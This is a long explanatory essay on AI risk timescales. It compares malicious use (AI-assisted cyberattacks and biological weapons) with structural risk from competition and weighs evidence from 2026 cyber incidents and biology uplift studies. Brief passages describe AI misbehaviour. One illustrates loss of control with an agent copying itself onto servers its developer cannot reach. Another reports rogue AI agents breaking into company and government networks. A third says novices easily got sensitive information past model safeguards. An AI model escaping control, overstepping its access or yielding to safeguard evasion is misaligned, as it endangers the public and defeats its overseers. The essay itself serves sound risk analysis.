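# Malicious use of AI in the next two years and structural risk over a decade: comparing their timescales and priorities

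## What are malicious-use risk and structural risk, and what does it mean to date them?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by cause. Malicious use, or misuse for short, means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Structural risk comes from how AI changes incentives, competition and the distribution of power, and it can arise even when no one intends harm and no system malfunctions. One common ranking treats misuse, above all cyberattacks and biological weapons, as the larger danger over the next year or two, and structural risk as the larger danger over a decade.

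This ranking is hard to check, partly because researchers disagree about which harms belong in each category. Also, "over a decade" might refer to when a disaster happens or to when it becomes unavoidable, and those dates can be far apart.

### The kinds of risk

Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can handle many kinds of task, from answering questions to writing software. A hacker who uses such a model to attack a power company's network is clearly misusing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same example. The paper is a Google DeepMind plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. It counts something as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent. This excludes a government that builds its own AI for attack,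 so the broader definition is safer for comparing risks.

An accident is harm that an AI system causes without anyone wanting it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, used the word for unintended and harmful behaviour in machine-learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid without the information that one line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. They call this a "mistake" and distinguish it from "misalignment", where the system in some broad sense knows that its output goes against what the developer wanted.

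Loss of control is the extreme case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI agent that had copied itself onto servers its developer could not reach, and kept working toward a goal nobody had set, would qualify. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a lower threshold. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that ran only on one company's computers but could not be reliably shut down could meet the European definition and fall well short of the report's. People who agree on the facts could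 therefore date loss of control years apart because they use different definitions.

Bengio and colleagues also separate active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have much meaningful control. The passive form closely resembles gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence that, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), requires no deliberate scheme by AI systems. It is closer to structural risk than to active loss of control.

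*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the clearest example of structural risk, which comes from nuclear strategy. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because some of its missiles and submarines would survive a first strike. If AI became good enough at sifting sensor data for rivals to find these weapons, each side would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. War could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned, nobody misused one and no autonomous weapon took part.

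Other classifications divide AI risks differently. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list four kinds of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The international report by Bengio and colleagues uses malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", meaning risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act instead applies "systemic risk" to any risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so help with a biological weapon can be a systemic risk under the Act and a malicious-use risk in the international report.

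### Why look at structure at all

In 2019, people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, where a person abused the technology or a system went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethics guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The causal chain is often much longer, with many more points where someone could have interrupted it.

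Their historical example is the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking timetables, which forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a continental war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how trains that ran exactly as their builders intended could make a catastrophe more likely.

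This draws on a distinction in social science between agency and structure. Someone who takes the agency view asks who did wrong, and whether the harm would have been avoided if a malicious person had lacked access or an engineer had been more careful. Someone who takes the structural view suspects that the risk would have stayed about the same even then, because the next person faced the same incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

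AI can change the situation that governments face, as in the nuclear case, but existing pressures also change how people build and use AI. The paper's example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when their new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

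The Uber case also shows a weakness in the argument, since one stubborn engineer who kept the brake enabled could well have saved that pedestrian. The structural view supports a broader claim that companies under that kind of pressure will keep making similar trade-offs, so replacing one engineer does little to reduce the overall crash rate. That claim can be true even when one person was to blame for a particular crash. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, later turned the idea into a test. A harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have been enough to prevent it.

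### The quarrel over the labels

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks the older labels, "accident" and "misuse", are harmful. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) classed the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival, as structural, "like climate change". In his view, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in exchange for a large personal benefit, and neither word describes these people.

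Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind plan, replied under Krueger's post that calling a product failure an "accident" doesn't stop people from assigning blame. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but kept half of his position, which was that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. He also narrowed his objection to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two categories. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, agreed with that objection and offered a case that fits neither word, in which two countries fight a war with advanced AI on both sides, each system does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

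Much of this exchange is about what "accident" connotes, which no evidence about AI will settle. The Byrnes case is more useful because it shows that the two-part scheme is incomplete, whatever the words connote. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) also shows this. It argues that the organisations building AI can complete all their safety processes and still drift toward failure, without negligence or malice. If that is right, some disasters will involve less personal fault than even Krueger's talk of recklessness implies.

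Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) made the most useful contribution a little earlier, in the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They treat structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including misuse. For example, a company might release a model openly because openness is good for its reputation, and a propagandist might then use the model to flood the internet with falsehoods. That scenario involves both malice and bad incentives. They therefore argue that it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk "is structural". One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other interventions. They do allow that some scenarios involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as competent companies handing more and more control to AI because that is the only way to keep up.

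In a later comment, Clarke said more simply that when things go wrong, the cause can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture. A reader added the scale lawyers use, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The Uber engineers would fall somewhere in the middle. Structure is not a point on that scale because it explains why so many people under the same pressure end up at the same point.

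This makes it hard to rank misuse against structural risk, because a ranking requires putting each harm in one category. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes competition as an amplifier of other risks rather than as a separate risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent revised their scores after concluding that competition causes quite severe harms through corner-cutting on safety and pressure to deploy. Anyone who adds such ratings to separate ratings for misuse may count the same deaths twice.

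A workable rule is to sort harms by intent first. A harm counts as misuse if someone intended it, whatever pressures gave that person access to the tool. It counts as structural if nobody intended it and no single person or system could have removed the danger by behaving better. This is a convention, and its drawback is that it classifies as misuse some harms that a less hurried industry would have prevented.

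### What "short-term" can mean

The time labels are no cleaner. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" and found several different things under each. They pulled out four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether the concern is today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come at once or much further into the future.
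- Certainty: how well people understand the problem, as against how speculative it is.
- Extremity: how large the effects would be.

Each is a sliding scale, and a risk can sit at the "near" end of one and the "far" end of another.

Mixing them up has led to at least one famous dispute about the wrong question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected, citing a survey of experts who did not expect such AI any time soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's warning never depended on superhuman AI being close. As Prunkl and Whittlestone read it, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now.

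The label "short-term" is similarly imprecise for misuse. An online scam that uses an AI-generated voice needs only existing systems, causes immediate harm and is well documented, though each case is small compared with a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic that someone starts with AI help is often called short-term too, but it is far more speculative and enormously larger, and its consequences could last for generations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that misuse and criminal risks are already more pronounced than others in actual incidents. This makes them more certain, but it doesn't show that they are the larger danger or that they began first, because a harm with a victim and a date is much easier to log as an incident than a slow change in who holds power.

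Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is most severe for risks that show up late in the statistics, as structural risks tend to. Many structural risks combine today's AI with effects that build up over years, a combination that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field was neglecting.

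Shah and colleagues include a long timescale in their definition of structural risk, whose cause must extend over long enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". The statement that structural risks are long-term is then partly true by definition and should not count as a finding. Kilian defines structural risk by its mechanisms, with no minimum duration, and calls it "a more pressing and near-term challenge to international security" than bad actors and accidents. Much of this disagreement probably comes from dating different things. The race between companies and states that Kilian has in mind is already running, but the worst results of such a race may be a long way off.

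### Four dates for one risk

It helps to stop asking when a risk "is" and to give it four separate dates. Onset is the date from which the harm becomes possible. The point of no return is the date after which nobody can prevent the harm, even if it has not yet occurred. The third date is that of the harm itself. The fourth is the last date on which a countermeasure can start and still work in time, and it follows from the point of no return by subtraction:

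latest start = point of no return − lead time

where lead time is the delay between starting a countermeasure and its taking effect.

Carbon emissions show how far apart the four can be. They are also a standard example of harm without misuse, because power stations and engines that burn fossil fuels work as their makers intended. For a low-lying coastal town that the rising sea will one day flood, onset came in the nineteenth century, when industry began to burn coal on a large scale. The sea keeps rising long after emissions stop, because oceans warm slowly and ice sheets melt slowly, so at some point there is enough carbon dioxide in the air to make the flood unavoidable, even though the town is still dry. Replacing all the power stations, vehicles and furnaces would take more than a year, so preventing the flood would mean starting well before that point.

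In an example with invented but plausible numbers, onset is 1850, the flood comes in 2100, and emissions must stop by 2050 to prevent it. If the replacement takes thirty years, it has to start by 2020. A resident in 2019 would have seen no damage, with the flood eighty-one years away and one year left to begin the replacement. The resident could truthfully have called this either a short-term or a long-term problem.

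The example also shows that the point of no return depends on which countermeasures one counts. If the town can build a sea wall in fifteen years, work can begin as late as 2085. The wall would protect only that town, but it makes the deadline sixty-five years later. So a date for the point of no return means little without a statement of what people could still do and who would do it.

With AI risks, too, the deadline for acting can fall before the harm. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it. If the countermeasure is to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, the point of no return is therefore release day, and the latest start is earlier by the time needed to test the model and decide whether to release it. The attack might come a week later, five years later, or never.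 Judged by this deadline, misuse can be a short-term risk even when the harm comes late, though other defences, such as better security at hospitals and power companies, have later deadlines.

Structural harms are harder to date. No single day will mark people's loss of influence over an economy that AI runs, and the point of no return may be hard to identify even afterwards. Preventing these harms probably also takes a long time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that when a situation pushes everyone toward risky behaviour, the effective remedy is often to change everyone's behaviour together. That requires a shared definition of the problem, a way to monitor compliance and a credible way to punish cheating, and no higher authority can impose these on countries. If such an agreement takes six years and the point of no return is seven years away, work has to start within a year, regardless of when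 the harm occurs.

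## Who argues that misuse comes first and structural risk later, and how does the argument run?

It is hard to find anyone who has defended the whole ranking in print. Some researchers explain why a terrorist with a good AI model could do enormous damage soon, and others explain why competition between companies and states could end badly over a longer period. The ranking combines these two arguments in the following steps.

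| | Premise | Subject | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse needs only a capable model and one willing person. | Capability and human motives | Capable models are widely available for years and nobody carries out a major attack |
| 2 | Models have the needed capability, or nearly do. | Capability | In controlled trials, novices with AI do no better than novices without it |
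| 3 | Structural harm needs wide adoption and many rounds of competition. | Society | One rushed decision by a government or company leads straight to disaster |
| 4 | Adoption and institutions change slowly. | Society | Companies and armies hand over major decisions within a year or two |
| 5 | Defences against misuse improve, while competitive pressure does not fade by itself. | Capability and society | Attackers keep their lead, or rivals slow down without any agreement |

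The conclusion is that misuse accounts for the larger share of the risk at first, and structural causes for the larger share later.

This conclusion does not quite follow, even if every premise is true. Suppose misuse carries a 2% chance of catastrophe a year now and 1% a year once defences have improved, while structural risk climbs from zero to 0.5% a year and stays there. Every line of the table could then be true, yet misuse would always be the larger risk. The five premises cover only timing and direction, so the argument also needs a premise about size: that structural risk will grow enough to overtake misuse within about ten years.

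The premises also differ in how soon researchers could disprove them. They can test within months how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but useful statistics on adoption take a few years. The claim that structural harm needs many rounds of competition is the hardest to test in advance, because the clearest evidence against it would be a disaster that came after only a few rounds.

### Why misuse might come early

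The case for early misuse rests on how many people could cause serious harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, write that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual" to do great damage. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They treat the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, so it would rise by orders of magnitude if AI assistants gave the skill to orders of magnitude more people.

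Some invented figures show how quickly the risk grows as more people become capable of an attack. If each capable person has a one-in-ten-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is each person's chance and n is the number of capable people. That is about 0.3% for 30,000 people and about 95% for 30 million. The calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely as the experts to attack and to succeed.

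Even the starting number is uncertain. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's lead author and director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put the number of virology PhDs at perhaps 30,000 on a 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*. In a later interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he spoke of "a few hundred virology PhDs", about a hundredth as many. A smaller starting group makes AI's contribution look larger. The number of people who would want to attack is also unknown.

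In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers what could go wrong if AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields arrives within a few years. He expects people who gain the ability to kill on a large scale through AI to be more dangerous than the experts who already have it. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely go together. Someone who can make a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the sort of person who shoots up a school usually lacks the skill and discipline. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive. It killed commuters in Tokyo with nerve gas in 1995, and a member trained in virology tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. An AI model that coached such people through the work over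 weeks or months could supply the missing expertise.

Amodei also raises an objection that he says he rarely hears, which is that the people who would gain most from an AI tutor may never use it to make a biological weapon. The work takes months of patience, the pathogen could well infect them, and they cannot easily choose who dies. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since the motive "only has to materialize once". Still, he would bet that an attack won't come as soon as one becomes widely possible, and the serious risk he describes builds up across millions of people over a few years. This complicates the ranking, because the danger could begin this year while an attack is still five years away, and by then structural risk should already be catching up.

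The word "only" in the first premise is also too strong for most weapons. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, points out that anyone who wants a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon still has to get the materials, manufacture the weapon and spread or deliver it without being caught. Such attacks are very rare, while cyberattacks happen all the time. Biological weapons probably come closest of the three to requiring only knowledge, but the premise fits hacking best, and Amodei observes that hacking is much less likely to kill people.

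Hendrycks and Amodei both said in 2023 when models might become capable enough. A podcast host asked Hendrycks how a model could explain how to make a civilisation-destroying virus if nobody had put the instructions online. Hendrycks replied that he was not claiming current models could do this. He said a model with PhD-level knowledge and some ability to reflect and brainstorm would be much more dangerous, and that this might be "a model on the order of like GPT-5 or 5.5". OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-4. He was counting in generations of models, so converting his remark into a forecast in years requires an assumption about OpenAI's release schedule.

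In July 2023, Amodei (2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*) told a US Senate subcommittee about six months of work with biosecurity experts on the steps in making biological weapons that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place. By January 2026 he thought that models were approaching the necessary knowledge or might already have it. Both of the 2023 forecasts have reached their target dates, so this part of the argument can now be tested against evidence more directly than the rest.

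### Why structural harm might come late

In Hendrycks's account, competition erodes human control in many small steps. A company gives its AI systems more decisions because its rivals do. As everything speeds up, people who insist on making the decisions themselves make worse ones. When AI causes problems, the obvious fix is more AI. Eventually people have only "nominal control". Hendrycks thought that if companies and countries failed to coordinate, humanity was fairly likely to become something like a second-class species, and that extinction would probably follow, though perhaps a long time after. No step requires a malicious person or a sudden breakthrough, but each depends on the ones before it, which is a decent reason to expect the worst effects to come late.

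The same interview describes a much faster route to war. A country that has the better AI but fears its rival will soon catch up has a reason to strike now. Windows on Theory ends an imagined disaster in a similar way. People blame AI for job losses, data-centre construction slows, and companies save scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. Then a terrorist attack that uses AI frightens the US government into keeping new models from the public. The United States and China race in secret, and one of them attacks while it believes it is ahead. Several things have to go wrong in turn, but they could do so within a few years, and the last step is a single decision. The premise about many rounds of competition is plausible for a slow loss of human influence but much weaker for war.

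The fourth premise concerns slowness. Slow adoption of AI by companies would delay structural harm, but if governments also respond slowly, any remedy would take longer to put in place, so work on it would have to begin earlier.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that even if extremely capable AI were only one or two years away, many of its effects on society might take a few years longer. This is about as close as he comes to the premise about adoption, and a few years is well short of a decade. He expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and said the technology's slow spread would "merely buy us time".

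Amodei is more pessimistic about institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, he wrote, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Windows on Theory doubts that governments always move at the same speed. They reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and AI may resemble climate change, which is politically contested and "gradual until it is not".

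### Whether defences catch up

Misuse will stop being the more pressing risk only if defenders gain on attackers. There are good reasons to expect this in cybersecurity. Software companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features bring in money, and Windows on Theory argues that this trade-off disappears if AI makes code almost free. Hospitals and city halls that cannot afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks around the clock. But attackers may adopt the new tools earlier, so they could still have the advantage in the short run.

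Biology looks worse because pathogens spread by themselves, whereas detection, vaccination and treatment require organising huge numbers of people very quickly. Amodei therefore expects much of the damage to come before any response. Windows on Theory is less definite about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. It treats restrictions on what models will answer as a way to "buy time" for other defences, such as screening synthetic DNA orders, because openly available models will keep improving.

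If Amodei is right, the argument doesn't hold for the most lethal misuse. Defenders can probably contain the less lethal kinds, but the risk of an engineered pandemic could stay high for the whole decade. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe misuse as a lasting danger, calling AI's power to help malicious people one of the most severe threats of "the coming decades".

The claim that competitive pressure will not fade by itself has firmer support. Hendrycks asked his listeners to imagine that the whole world agrees there is a 5% chance that AI exterminates humanity or pushes it aside. A military might build the AI anyway if it believes that holding back means certain destruction, and governments accepted a similar trade-off with nuclear weapons. He thought they might stop at 30%. He gave no basis for these percentages, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because better evidence of danger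 need not slow a race between rivals who fear losing even more. He saw some hope in international coordination, which is consistent with the claim that the pressure will not fade by itself.

### First, largest and most worth working on

The risk that comes first may not be the largest, and the largest may not be the one most worth working on, since the work might achieve little. For Hendrycks, the first and largest risks were different. In 2023 he thought that a coming generation of chatbots might be able to help with a biological weapon, but he called racing, with the dependence it brings, "the one that I'm most concerned about". He told Time the same year that competitive pressures were "the largest risk factor". He worried more about armies than companies, and gave an international arms race an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity.

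When Schmidt Sciences later asked about his work, he said he focused on estimating whether AI could make a bioweapon or attack critical infrastructure. In one project, virology students photographed their benches and petri dishes, uploaded the pictures and asked a model what to do next. These risks are not his largest worry, but a machine-learning researcher can measure what a model knows about viruses and has few ways to stop an arms race.

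His dates for the structural danger don't match the ranking either. He told Time he would have to work for another 20 years at most, because by then AI would have automated his job or everyone would be dead. On the podcast he said the next few years might show whether countries would coordinate, because an arms race would be very hard to leave once governments were spending something like a trillion dollars on it. On these dates, the onset of the harm is up to two decades away, but the deadline for preventing it may come much sooner.

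The *Overview* does not give a timetable either. Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks into four categories by whether the cause is intentional, structural, accidental or internal to the AI. The paper covers malicious use first, but its chapters are not ordered by when they expect each risk to occur.

Amodei did give the senators a timetable, with three parts:

- Short term: problems of current or imminent systems, such as bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation.
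- Medium term, in two to three years: misuse for large-scale destruction, above all through biology.
- Long term: AI systems that act with growing autonomy and become hard to control, at the extreme as a threat to humanity as a whole.

Amodei had used the same division two weeks earlier, as Oreskovic (2023) described for *Fortune* in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. The scheme closely resembles the ranking of misuse first and structural risk later, except that its long-term danger is loss of control and does not include competition. Amodei placed the only plainly structural risk in the medium term, alongside the biological danger, warning that rapid gains in science and engineering could change the balance of power between nations.

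According to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), Amodei told the senators that the medium term posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". His written testimony also gives imminence and severity as the reasons to test models for national-security dangers first. He did not call misuse the largest risk, and a smaller risk can rank first on this combination if it is close enough. He found the long-term risks too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle easily, and suggested working on nearer ones as practice. That practice may not carry over to structural risk. A company that tests its models for knowledge of pathogens learns how to test models, but probably learns little about how to get its rivals to slow down.

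*The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, no longer gives a timetable. It lists five risks: AI systems with dangerous goals of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change. Amodei is "likely substantially more" worried about people using AI to seize power than about small groups using it to destroy. He explains that the strongest actors are best placed to seize power, whereas destruction can come from any of many weak attackers. If all intended harm counts as misuse, a dictatorship that uses AI to entrench itself is a case of misuse. The misuse that worries Amodei more is therefore different from the cyberattacks and biological weapons at the centre of the ranking, and it could last for decades if nobody can overthrow the regime.

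Amodei's June essay again orders risks by when they arrive. Cyber risk is already here, biological risk "may soon follow", and serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". This sequence doesn't include competition or a ten-year timescale. Amodei wants policy to address the dangers emerging now while preparing for later ones, and this recommendation doesn't depend on which danger is largest.

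Similar terms can also divide the risks differently. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies, and sorted the concerns in them into "proximate" and "structural" safety. They found that governments focus overwhelmingly on proximate concerns, which in their scheme are disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, but not biological weapons. Their structural category includes AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, which most other researchers would classify as loss of control.

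Iluobe and Selvan write that the split is not, to their knowledge, established, and that neither category matters more than the other. They suggest that politicians notice proximate harms because these are easier to observe and because deepfakes often target politicians themselves. A risk can therefore come first on a government's agenda because it is the most visible, regardless of when it would occur or how large it is. In their view, the longer-term risks of dependence on technology are already building up.

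Windows on Theory probably comes closest to making the whole argument. Its author expects attackers to gain from AI in the short run and defenders to win in cybersecurity later. If the next five to ten years go very badly, the author guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", in which economic, political and social strains build up into a crisis. But the author does not claim that misuse is the larger danger for the next two years. The hot mess is also a broad category, described as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above", and it includes terrorist attacks and AI accidents as well as competition. A category that covers so many causes has an advantage over any single one, so the author's guess is weak evidence that competition in particular will overtake misuse.

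## How well does the evidence support a one- to two-year horizon for malicious use?

Cyberattacks and biological weapons usually top lists of short-term risks, but the evidence for them differs greatly. In autumn 2026, attackers with AI tools broke into computer systems so often that British and American authorities issued warnings. Nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with AI's help, so the evidence on biology comes from experiments with beginners and from attempts that AI companies say they stopped.

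*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how smaller wars and AI could affect terrorism, breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three quantities. In the simplest case they multiply:

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × severity

The 2026 cyber reports mostly cover the number of attempts, and the biology experiments mostly measure the success rate. Neither directly measures severity, which is what a catastrophe depends on most.

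### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attackers take software that security teams built to test their own defences and run it on cheap open models, or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. These tools work faster than a human attacker, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found no attacks that exploited new kinds of weakness, and said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

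The best-known of these tools is Artex, which its makers released as open-source software in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of the American warnings, attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet data up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, of which 7,596, about 90%, first appeared after the removal. Taking the tool down therefore seems to have done little to stop its spread, though some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams rather than attackers.

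On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that the bureau named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Earlier that week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators.

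ThreatRoundup points out that the FBI gave no number of incidents, and the size of the rise is hard to judge from words like "marked" and "numerous".

The attacks also require less skill than before. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, described a breach of a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target, asked an AI agent to find a way in and gave it almost no further guidance. The agent got in after 90 minutes. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many of them get adequate results from older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

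AI is also exposing software weaknesses faster than before. In early November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is only partly reassuring, because a fix doesn't protect people who haven't installed it, and the NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws their victims could already have patched.

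Some of the year's AI-driven breaches were not misuse. Pazzanese noted in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that rogue AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into hundreds of company and government networks in the United States and Australia. Nobody intended those breaches, so under the rule of sorting by intent they belong with accidents or loss of control. Counting every "AI hack" in 2026 as misuse would overstate how much of the danger comes from malicious people.

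### Why frequent attacks are not yet a catastrophe

The victims the NCSC describes suffered anything from outages to a full compromise of their systems. These harms are serious, but societies recover from them. A cyber catastrophe would require many essential services to fail together and stay down long enough for large numbers of people to die. Whether that happens depends on how closely systems are linked, how quickly engineers can restore them and whether anyone wants to cause such a collapse. The number of break-ins is weak evidence about any of these.

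More attacks could still bring a catastrophe closer, but the risk probably rises more slowly than the number of attacks. If one attack in a million turns into a disaster, twice as many attacks would mean about twice the risk only if the new attacks resembled the old ones. A tool that makes attacks easier mainly adds attackers who previously lacked the skill or patience, and they go after organisations that have neglected basic security. The most capable attackers, who could already reach a power grid, gain less from a tool that finds unpatched software.

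Attackers' motives also limit the damage. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, though it is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A ransomware gang needs a victim that can pay, and a spy wants the network to keep running, so both have reasons to avoid a general collapse. A state at war might want one, which is partly why the worst cyber scenarios are hard to separate from conflict between states.

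The most specific official forecast matches the short horizon. In its annual report of November 2026, the NCSC called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. The headline of the agency's announcement, *Cyber chief*, referred to attacks "within two years". But one attack on one operator would fulfil the ransomware forecast, and ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure long predate capable AI. In 2021, criminals without such AI caused a major American fuel pipeline to shut down for several days.

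A break in encryption or better offensive AI could change the picture. Skinner reports a warning from the head of the internet company Cloudflare that AI could threaten existing encryption standards. Banks, hospitals and governments rely on the same few standards, so a practical break could expose them all at once, whereas an ordinary software flaw exposes only the organisations that run that software. On offensive AI, Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* a week after its reassuring remarks about old weaknesses. If AI agents routinely found new flaws in well-defended systems, good practice would no longer be enough to stop attacks.

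A one- to two-year horizon is well supported for frequent and costly cyberattacks, which are already happening. For a cyber catastrophe, the evidence shows that attempts are increasing, but there is little sign yet that the worst outcomes are getting worse.

### What the biology experiments found

Researchers study biological misuse by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they had before. They usually give one group AI and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results.

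The best-known early study came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest published an exercise in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. Experts judged how viable the plans were, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. LongtermWiki, an online reference site, puts the sample at 15 teams, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The models also dated from 2023, so the study is now out of date.

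Newer models help a lot with problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks, typically one each. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About nine in ten novices with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

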